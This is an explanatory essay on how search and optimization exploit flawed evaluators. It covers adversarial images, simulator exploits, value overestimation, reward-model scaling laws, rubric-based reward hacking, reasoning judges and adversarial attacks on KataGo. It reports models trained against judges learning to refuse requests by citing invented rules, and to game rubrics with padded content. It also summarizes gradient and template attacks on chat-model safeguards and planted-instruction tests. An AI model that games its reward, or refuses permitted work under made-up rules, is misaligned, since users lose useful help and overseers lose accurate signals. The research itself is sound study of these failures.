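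Random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than optimized ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, optimized changes of about 6% of the pixel range were enough to make one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them. When noise made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

A linear score shows why the direction of a change matters so much. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of m pixels, and the weights all have the same size w but different signs. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient raises the score by m·ε·w. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about √m·ε·w. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the gradient step moves the score about 28 times as far. Best-of-n over random directions would need more than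 10⁴⁴ samples to get half the increase from one gradient step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers also have this problem, although people often describe it as a flaw of deep networks.

Checking inputs with a second network is only a partial safeguard. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples also fool networks with a different design or different training images. In a test of two similar MNIST networks, 20% of the examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one, and 7% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one. Research on adversarial examples is still active, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites a decade of attacks, defenses and attempted explanations.

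### High scores for unrecognizable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search that started from random pixels instead of a real photograph. The search kept the highest-scoring image so far for each category. Within 50 generations, it had found images for every digit that look like static to people but that an MNIST classifier labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

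The same method worked less well on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 22%, though images of static still reached 99% in 45 categories. The researchers then evolved small networks that compute each pixel's color from its position, which produces regular patterns. Median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural images. Gradient steps from a nearly uniform image also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the resulting images were unrecognizable.

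Many of the patterns contain some piece of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. In many images, removing some of the repeated pieces slightly lowered the classifier's confidence, so the repetition had raised the score. The classifier had learned what distinguishes a remote control from 999 other categories, which does not require learning what a whole one looks like. It also divides all possible images among its categories, and real photographs are only a tiny part of the images in each. The highest-scoring images can therefore look very different from any photograph, as in extremal Goodhart.

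Even when the scores of three different networks were averaged, the search found images that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Retraining with the fooling images as a separate category cut median confidence from 88% to 12% on ImageNet but gave no protection on MNIST, even after 15 rounds.

### A classifier that yields recognizable images

With a different kind of classifier, the same optimization produces pictures of the right thing. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one trained to minimize

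the average over images of max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

where y is the correct label and δ is any change below a small size limit. During training, the procedure looks for the small change that hurts most and then teaches the classifier the correct label for the changed image. When the researchers raised this classifier's score for a category by gradient steps, people could recognize the category in the result. Raising the "zebra" score of a horse, for example, gave it stripes.

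After such training, faint patterns can no longer change the score much. Raising it a lot requires visible changes, and the ones that work tend to be real features of the category. Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the robust classifier was right on only 45% of test images, compared with 57% for the AlexNet that gave high scores to static.

The starting images might explain part of the resemblance. Santurkar and colleagues started from a random image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real photographs of the target category, and limited how far the result could move from it. However, starting from a photograph of something else also produced images that resembled the target. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) compared two kinds of robust classifier with an ordinary one, using changes of the same size. The results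 resembled the target category only for the robust classifiers.

Recognizable images can still get inflated scores. Santurkar and colleagues' images got 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, while BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, got 233. But their images did worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, getting 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples that also fool the classifier behind the Inception Score. If so, optimizing images against one classifier also inflated a score based on another.

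Robust training also doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the intended features. One robust classifier for horses and zebras had learned little about the animals and relied on the background, so raising its score didn't turn one animal into the other.

### Policies that work only in the simulator

A world model is the kind of predictive network that a robot controller plans with. A developer can also use one to generate whole training episodes without the real environment, as *DreamTest* (2026) explains. An agent that trains in these episodes searches for a policy that scores well in the model.

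In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model of a scene from the video game Doom on 10,000 episodes of random play. Monsters shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to maximize its survival time inside the model.

In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing throughout some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the world model's internal state as input, which made the model's errors easier to exploit.

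The remedy was to add randomness. The model predicts a range of possible next states, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At low temperature it nearly always picks a likely state, and at high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested all five in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
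|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores were no better than chance. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire whatever the player does, so almost any controller gets a full score without a clever exploit, and the scores can't guide the search. The gap between simulated and real scores at 1.00 is better evidence that the search was exploiting the model's errors.

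Randomness probably helps because an exploit depends on the simulator responding the same way each time. Too much randomness makes the task so hard that the controller learns less, which may be why the real score fell again at 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only because they ran every controller for 100 episodes in the real game. If they had used only the simulated scores, they would have picked 0.10, which had the lowest real score of the five temperatures.

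For harder tasks, they proposed a loop in which the new controller plays in the real environment, the model learns from the recordings, and the controller trains again. The recordings would then include the situations that the controller's exploits lead to.

### Short simulations

A world model's errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a simulation has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it is still correct is 86% after 15 steps, 13% after 200, and less than 1% after 500. A search also favors simulations whose errors make the outcome look better.

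In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) therefore used many short simulations instead of a few long ones. Each ran for k steps from a state the agent had actually visited, and the agent's policy learned from the results.

They proved limits on how far the return predicted by the model can exceed the real one. Let ε be the model's error per step, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Leaving out a common factor, the part of the limit that comes from model error is

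γ·ε / (1 − γ)² for simulations of unlimited length
k·ε / (1 − γ) for simulations of k steps

With γ = 0.99, the first is 9,900ε. The second is 100ε for one step and 1,500ε for 15.

Shorter rollouts are not always better, because they start from states collected under an older policy, which may differ from those the new policy would reach. The part of the limit that accounts for this mismatch shrinks as the rollout length k grows. Under a pessimistic assumption about how the model's error grows as the policy changes, the best k was zero, which means not using the model at all. The researchers then measured that growth and found it slower than assumed, especially with more training data. If the model's error is low enough, the best k under the revised limit is above zero.

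The experiments supported this. On Hopper, a simulated robot that learns to hop, the best schedule increased k from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit, 200 steps did worse, and simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short simulations, the model's predicted returns closely tracked the real ones on Hopper, and across all the tasks they tended to be too low rather than too high. The short horizon doesn't fully explain these results, because the method also drew each prediction at random from one of several separately trained networks, and a policy that exploits an error in one network may fail in the others.

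### Overestimated actions

A short simulation leaves out everything after its last step. Janner and colleagues' method left the longer-term consequences to a value function, which has errors of its own. Many such functions learn by a rule like that of Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the rule moves the estimate toward

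r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favors actions whose estimates are too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for n actions that are all worth the same, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.82ε for ten actions.

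This is another case of the optimizer's curse, but the inflated estimate also becomes a training target. It raises the estimate for the previous state, which raises the estimate for the state before that. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's experiments with a simulated robot, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. They also calculated how accurate the estimates must be for the agent to find the best route. For a route of 60 steps with five actions at each, the bound on ε was about 0.009 when reaching the goal is worth 1.

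In the roulette example in *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), an agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away, which pays nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at more than 22 dollars, so the agent would keep playing. Every bet leads back to the same table, so a lucky bet's high estimate raises the estimates for all the others.

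Van Hasselt's solution was to learn two sets of estimates from separate experiences, then use one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. An action overestimated by chance in the first set is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second, so the upward bias disappears. The result can instead be too low, because the selected action may not be the best one.

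Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested the idea on DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari games at a human level. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates rose. A version that used an older copy of the network to supply the values raised the median score across games from 93.5% of the human level to 114.7%. Overestimation isn't always harmful. DQN played Pong perfectly despite it. If every action's estimate is too high by the same amount, the program still chooses the same action.

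### Designs that exploit the predictor

Engineers and biologists search for designs in a similar way. They train a predictor on past experiments, such as measurements of protein brightness, and then change the design to raise the prediction. Valid designs often occupy only a small part of the input space, and a gradient search easily leaves that part.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared methods on seven design tasks. Each method learned from a fixed set of past designs and could not test new ones during the search. For plain gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor, the results were:

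| Task | Source of the true value | Best past design | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | Exact | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | Exact | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Hopper robot's controller | Exact | 1.000 | 1.035 |
| DNA that binds a protein | Exact | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| Superconductor | Trained model | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Fluorescent protein | Trained model | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| DNA with high ribosome loading | Trained model | 0.593 | 0.695 |

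For the Ant robot, the search made the designs much worse. On five tasks it beat the best past design, but on three of these the "true" value came from another trained model, which, like the gold model for language, may overrate the same designs as the predictor. Among the tasks with exact true values, only the DNA task shows a clear gain. Its designs are eight-letter sequences, with only 65,536 possibilities, all valid, whereas the Ant's body has 60 adjustable numbers.

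The scores also overstate how well every method performs, because each score is the best true value among 128 proposed designs. The other 127 designs can all fail without lowering it.

Trabucco and colleagues' own method lowers the predictor's scores where a search is likely to go. During training, it takes a past design and runs 50 gradient steps to raise the prediction, which produces an adversarial input. It then trains the predictor f to minimize

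½ · average of (f(x) − y)² over past designs + α · (average f over adversarial inputs − average f over past designs)

The first part fits the measured values y. The second lowers predictions on the adversarial inputs and raises them on the past designs. Nobody has to build or test the adversarial inputs, since the method doesn't use their true values. The final search starts from the best past design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training lowered the scores.

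The weight α sets how cautious the predictor is. If α is too small, the predictor still overrates some designs, and if it is too large, the search can't move away from past designs at all. The researchers proved that with a large enough α and several assumptions about the network, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value.

This method was the only one to beat the best past design on all seven tasks. Its average normalized score was 0.985, against 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average of several predictors. But the conservative method didn't help where the ordinary predictor already worked. On the task of finding DNA that binds a protein, it scored 0.945, against 0.977 for plain gradient ascent. All these results come from existing data and software, so they provide little evidence about how often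 such designs would fail in a laboratory.

### The cost of checking

The harm an overrated candidate does depends heavily on how hard it is to discover the error. A person can see at a glance that an image is just noise, and a developer can run a video game controller hundreds of times. But researchers have to make a new protein or build a robot's body before they can test it.

Suppose one in 20 of the designs that a search proposes works, and that they succeed or fail independently. A laboratory that can test 128 of them has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that works, while a team that can build only one has a 5% chance. The usefulness of the same search and predictor therefore depends on how many designs can be tested. The laboratory could still find none that work if the designs are all variations on one idea, because a single error in the predictor could then make all 128 fail.

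Tests that are easy to run also improve the evaluator, since they provide correct labels for the inputs it overrates. Ha and Schmidhuber's loop depends on this. Where tests are too hard to run, a designer has little choice but to stay close to past designs, as the conservative method does, even though this rules out some good ones.

A check can come too late if the system acts first. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a security camera that accepts a noise pattern as someone's face. A guard would reject the pattern, but the door may open without a guard checking. A robot that plans with a world model tests each plan by carrying it out. If it replans after every action, it can recover from a wrong turn, but not from stepping off a ledge that the model predicted was solid ground.

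## How much better must an evaluator become to withstand more search?

A developer can make a search ten times stronger by drawing ten times as many samples. Keeping the results reliable may also require a better evaluator, which means more training data, a larger model or longer reasoning before each judgment. Whether evaluators can remain reliable depends on how fast these requirements grow as the search grows.

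For an evaluator to withstand ten times as many samples, adversarial inputs must be ten times rarer. In Huang and colleagues' worst-case bound, the evaluator's mean squared error must be ten times smaller. Reducing the error that much requires ten times as many training examples if the error is inversely proportional to their number, or a hundred times as many if it is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

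### A law for training data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law for evaluators that learn from pairwise comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the search may use, the largest attainable gain in true value over the base policy grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

More search helps until K reaches about log M. After that, only more comparisons raise the limit.

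In their model, every possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Someone fixes the pairs to compare before knowing the values or the prompt. However the evaluator turns the M results into scores, the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K comes from the search. Raising the average of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ takes a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). A search limited to K nats of divergence can therefore gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect evaluator.

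The part with M comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the values are independent, the comparisons give no information about responses outside this set, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The best possible choice is the best of the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the highest of that many normal draws is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

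Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this form is achievable. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which needs no more than M comparisons and ranks all the responses. About p√(2M) of the responses are relevant to a given prompt. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and returns the highest-ranked, which gains about σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when both budgets are large. If the labels are noisy, they rank each response by the share of comparisons it won, and the errors average out as M grows.

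For best-of-n, K is about log n. More samples therefore stop helping when n is somewhere between p√(2M) and 2pM. To make ten times as many samples useful, a developer needs between 10 and 100 times as many comparisons. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the model gives these ranges:

| Comparisons (M) | Samples at which the gain levels off | Largest gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
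| 1,000 | 45 to 2,000 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 450 to 200,000 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| 10 million | 4,500 to 20 million | 3.6 to 5.4 |

The ranges are wide partly because the pairs are fixed in advance. With noise-free labels, a developer who chooses each pair after seeing the earlier results can sort m responses with about m·log₂ m comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer could rank about 21,000 responses instead of about 775. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

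Doubling the gain requires log M to grow fourfold, so M must be raised to its fourth power. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 10¹⁶. Search also needs far more samples to double the gain, going from 100 to about 100 million even with a perfect evaluator. Very good responses are rare in a normal distribution, so adding comparisons or samples brings steeply diminishing returns. The law doesn't imply that the evaluator falls increasingly behind the search.

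### Testing the law

In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, which defined true value. They labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used the labels to train evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They raised the number of labelled pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. Each evaluator then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any number of responses, n.

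A straight line in √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest evaluator without noise, a line in √M explained only 80%, and a line in M explained 57%.

The data fit log M almost as well as √(log M). For the smallest evaluator, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(log M) explained 99.2%. Statistical tests favored the square root only for the larger evaluators. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but they diverge when extrapolated. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would require squaring M, rather than raising M to the fourth power as the square root implies. The fitted lines also have a free intercept, so they don't confirm either doubling rule exactly. They describe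 the height of the peak, not the number of samples needed to reach it, so they don't test the prediction that the useful n grows as a power of M.

The theory's least realistic assumption is that a comparison carries no information about other responses. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the evaluators had not been trained on comparisons of the responses they scored. If the assumption held, training would not have made their scoring any better. All of the measured gain came from generalizing, which the theory represents only through the parameter p. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation behind it.

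Generalizing can make an evaluator much better or much worse than the theory suggests. From a few comparisons, it may learn to recognize broken code in millions of new answers. It may also learn that longer is better and score millions of long answers too high. The ideal evaluator in the proof gives every unfamiliar response an average score, so further search brings no gain but does no harm, whereas a real evaluator may give one a very high score. The law describes the best gain that the data allow, and a search that goes past the peak can do much worse.

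### A weaker and a stronger verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a verifier's accuracy more directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. For each question, a rubric listed what a good answer should contain, and a verifier checked which points the answer met. A panel of three stronger models checked the same points, but its judgments were not used in training.

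| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False positives before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| False positives before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
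| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The last two rows count only points that the verifier had just begun to credit, so they show what the model was learning at that stage of training. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 with the weaker verifier and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the score was still rising when training ended.

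Before training, the weaker verifier made between two and four times as many false positives as the stronger one. During training, its runs produced about seven times as many incorrect credits, so selection widened the gap. The experiment compared only two verifiers, so it doesn't show how accurate a verifier has to be to prevent a decline, and a longer or stronger search might raise the requirement.

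The stronger verifier made fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both verifiers gave credit when an answer covered only part of a point, implied something without stating it, or mentioned a related idea. Repeating the medical experiment with the weaker verifier and generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced about the same rise in incorrect credits. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the evaluator's quality mattered more than the generator's size.

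### Larger evaluators and more computation

Making image classifiers robust through added computation alone takes a very large amount of it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on altered versions of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The alterations were designed to fool the classifiers. They varied the classifiers' size and the amount and quality of the data. Their best classifier labelled 74% of attacked images correctly after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. They estimate from their formulas that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

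The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, about the same as people's accuracy in a small test. Some attacks had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fit, so part of the remaining error came from incorrect labels rather than from the classifier.

Larger image models also make fewer mistakes on unusual images without such training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The attacks included random changes, geometric masks and corrupted photographs, so the average is better evidence about unusual inputs than about optimized ones.

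*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the computation used by attacker and defender when language models classify text. Its main attack used gradients to find ten tokens that, added to a text, would make the classifier mislabel it. Size alone was not a reliable defense. Enlarging the classifier from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from almost 100% to less than 20%, but made no apparent difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

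The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacked texts and measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. At every model size, doubling the computation used for this training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. The attacker therefore gains more than the defender when both double their computation and the model size stays fixed. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse.

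The attacker's computation covers only one text, while the defender trains the classifier once and uses it on every text. So even if the defender gains less from additional computation than the attacker does, it can still make each attack require too much computation to be worthwhile. But this doesn't help much when a developer runs a search against its own evaluator, because the developer wants the search to be strong and willingly provides the computation.

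Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to examine how much computation it takes to maintain a fixed standard as models grow. On the spam task, the computation needed to keep the attack's success rate at or below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of the parameter count, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Pretraining computation grew in proportion to model size, so defense computation fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

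These figures are for an attack with a fixed number of steps, so they don't contradict the attacker's advantage when both sides use more compute. They may also be too optimistic, because small models trained for more rounds than large ones, which probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. Classifiers trained only on texts with random added tokens didn't meet the standard against the gradient attack at any size.

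How much a larger model helps also depends on the type of search. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that when a chat model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a gradient-based attack on its safeguards took about 20 times as much compute, but an attack using ready-made templates took only 2.8 times as much. Some of this increase doesn't reflect better judgment, because a larger model takes more compute to run. Gradient attacks are also a harsher test than most evaluators face in best-of-n.

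### Evaluators that reason before judging

A developer can also spend more computation on each judgment. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models reason longer before answering, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring a planted instruction, the attacks' success rate often fell toward zero. When the rules were ambiguous, as with some requests for harmful information, attackers kept finding loopholes.

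*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in twelve open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Increasing the budget 160-fold therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of only 2.6. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

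The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on how well the model perceives its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested models that read both images and text. Extra computation helped models that were already fairly robust, but helped the others little or not at all against gradient-based attacks. If a model misreads an image and has no other information about it, more reasoning can't correct the error.

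These experiments tested whether models follow instructions under attack. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead studied judges that supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores. With judges that scored answers immediately, the gold score rose and then fell in every run. Larger judges of this kind raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising.

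A judge's ordinary accuracy would not have predicted the effect of training against it. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained without that reasoning scored 86.0. Training against the first raised the gold score, while training against the second led to the usual decline.

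When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models trained against the successful judges had learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and state that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge gave these useless answers high scores. GPT-4.1, which judged a separate benchmark, also preferred them. On creative writing, one 8-billion-parameter model that answered this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The small judge had become good enough that optimizing against it exposed a weakness in the gold judge, perhaps because the small judge had learned that weakness along with the reasoning.

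Reasoning also strengthens the search. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test with a deliberately flawed reward, in which models that reasoned before answering exploited the flaw sooner than models that didn't, though both eventually exploited it almost fully. The best judges may also gain little from more reasoning. In *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for agents that operate computers, extra reasoning improved the weakest judge by a few percentage points and the strongest hardly at all.

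### Is checking easier than producing?

Evaluators may be able to withstand stronger search partly because checking a solution is often easier than producing it. Finding two factors of 8,051 may take dozens of divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. People can also follow proofs they could never have discovered. A model should therefore be able to recognize many solutions that it rarely produces, and because checking takes less computation, a developer can check each candidate several times.

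The number of checks needed per candidate grows very slowly with the size of the search if the checks make independent mistakes. If each check catches half of the wrong answers that earlier checks missed, a search with ten times as many samples needs only three or four more checks per candidate to keep the same chance of accepting a wrong answer, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10.

The objection is that repeated checking works on typical errors, but search selects unusual ones. If a few wrong answers contain a flaw that none of the checks can detect, repeated checking removes the other wrong answers and then stops helping.

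Rejecting a wrong answer can also be harder than accepting a right one. Multiplying the factors is enough to confirm or reject a factorization. But to reject a long argument, the evaluator has to find the mistake, which may be in one sentence out of hundreds. The search leaves the wrong arguments whose mistakes are hardest to find.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass a fixed check more often. Accepted answers can still become more reliable overall. In the earlier example, a generator was right 20% of the time, the check accepted 5% of its wrong answers, and 17% of accepted answers were wrong. If a better generator is right 60% of the time and the check accepts 15% of its wrong answers, only 9% of accepted answers are wrong. But developers most want a strong search on hard problems, and on those where the better generator is still right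 only 20% of the time, 38% of accepted answers are wrong.

Current judges' mistakes are far from independent. *OSReward* found that the top judges tended to fail on the same difficult cases, and a majority vote among the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but a developer doesn't know in advance which judge to believe.

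Adding judges can make a majority vote more likely to accept a wrong answer, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of 25 judges will accept it about 85% of the time. Requiring all 25 to agree would avoid this, but would also reject many correct answers.

The checking argument is strongest when a correct answer has features that a wrong one can't have. Yano and colleagues showed that best-of-n can keep improving even if the scores contain extreme values, as long as correct answers dominate among the highest scores. Factorization meets this condition because multiplying a wrong pair of factors never gives the original number. An essay or a research plan usually doesn't, because a bad one can have almost any feature an evaluator looks for.

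### When the checker doesn't learn

A formal proof checker tests whether every step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It has no training data and doesn't estimate plausibility. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof, however many proofs the search tries. More search can then only raise the chance of finding a valid proof, so the checker doesn't have to improve.

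But someone still has to judge whether the proved statement is the intended one. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists and a formal proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is easy. The checker works correctly, but the statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A stronger search may find such a shortcut sooner, since a useless program is often the easiest to prove correct.

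Zaremba and colleagues compare this division to the one between a law and the judges who apply it. They tested how well a model applies a clear rule, and left the problem of writing rules without loopholes to other research. A proof checker solves only the problem of applying the rules.

This still makes the problem much simpler, because a person can examine one statement before the search begins, and that work doesn't increase with the number of proofs. The advantage disappears if the search may also choose the statement. For example, a system might translate a question into formal language in 1,000 ways and keep any version it can prove. This favors translations that are too weak or that contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. If a learned evaluator judges the translations, the search again selects for its mistakes.

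Rubrics have a similar weakness. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, even when a model was trained with the stronger verifier, judges with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while judges without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers became less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including content, so even a verifier that applied them perfectly would have given credit for the added content.

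## Does training an evaluator on the inputs that fool it make it robust?

Training an evaluator on the inputs that fool it usually protects it against those inputs, and it can make new ones harder to find. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, where newly trained attackers still found ways to beat each defended program. The method, called adversarial training, is a loop:

1. Attack. The developer freezes the evaluator and runs a search against it for bad candidates with high scores.
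2. Label. A person, an answer key or a finished game shows what these candidates are really worth.
3. Retrain. The developer adds the correctly labelled inputs to the ordinary training data and trains the evaluator on the mixture. The ordinary data keep it from getting worse at its normal work.
4. Repeat. The next attack targets the retrained evaluator.

Labels are easy to get in Go, because playing a game to the end shows who won, and in arithmetic, because the problems have answer keys. For an essay or a piece of advice, someone has to judge the quality, and a strong attack produces the cases that are hard to judge.

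Testing a retrained evaluator on the old inputs gives little evidence of its robustness. Suppose a spam filter accepts messages that spell "free" as "fr3e", and its developer trains it on 1,000 of them. The filter may then reject every such message and still accept "f-r-e-e". A better test is to let an attacker search for new inputs that fool the retrained filter. An image classifier for handwritten digits failed this kind of test even after 15 rounds of retraining on images that had fooled it.

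### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions examined per move. With about 64 visits, recent versions play better than any human.

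Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker began with a random network and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan around them. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

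The first successful attack made KataGo stop playing too soon. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the game were settled, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that prevents KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

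The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

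Training this cyclic attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack won all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won a game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

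### Why more search is a costly defence

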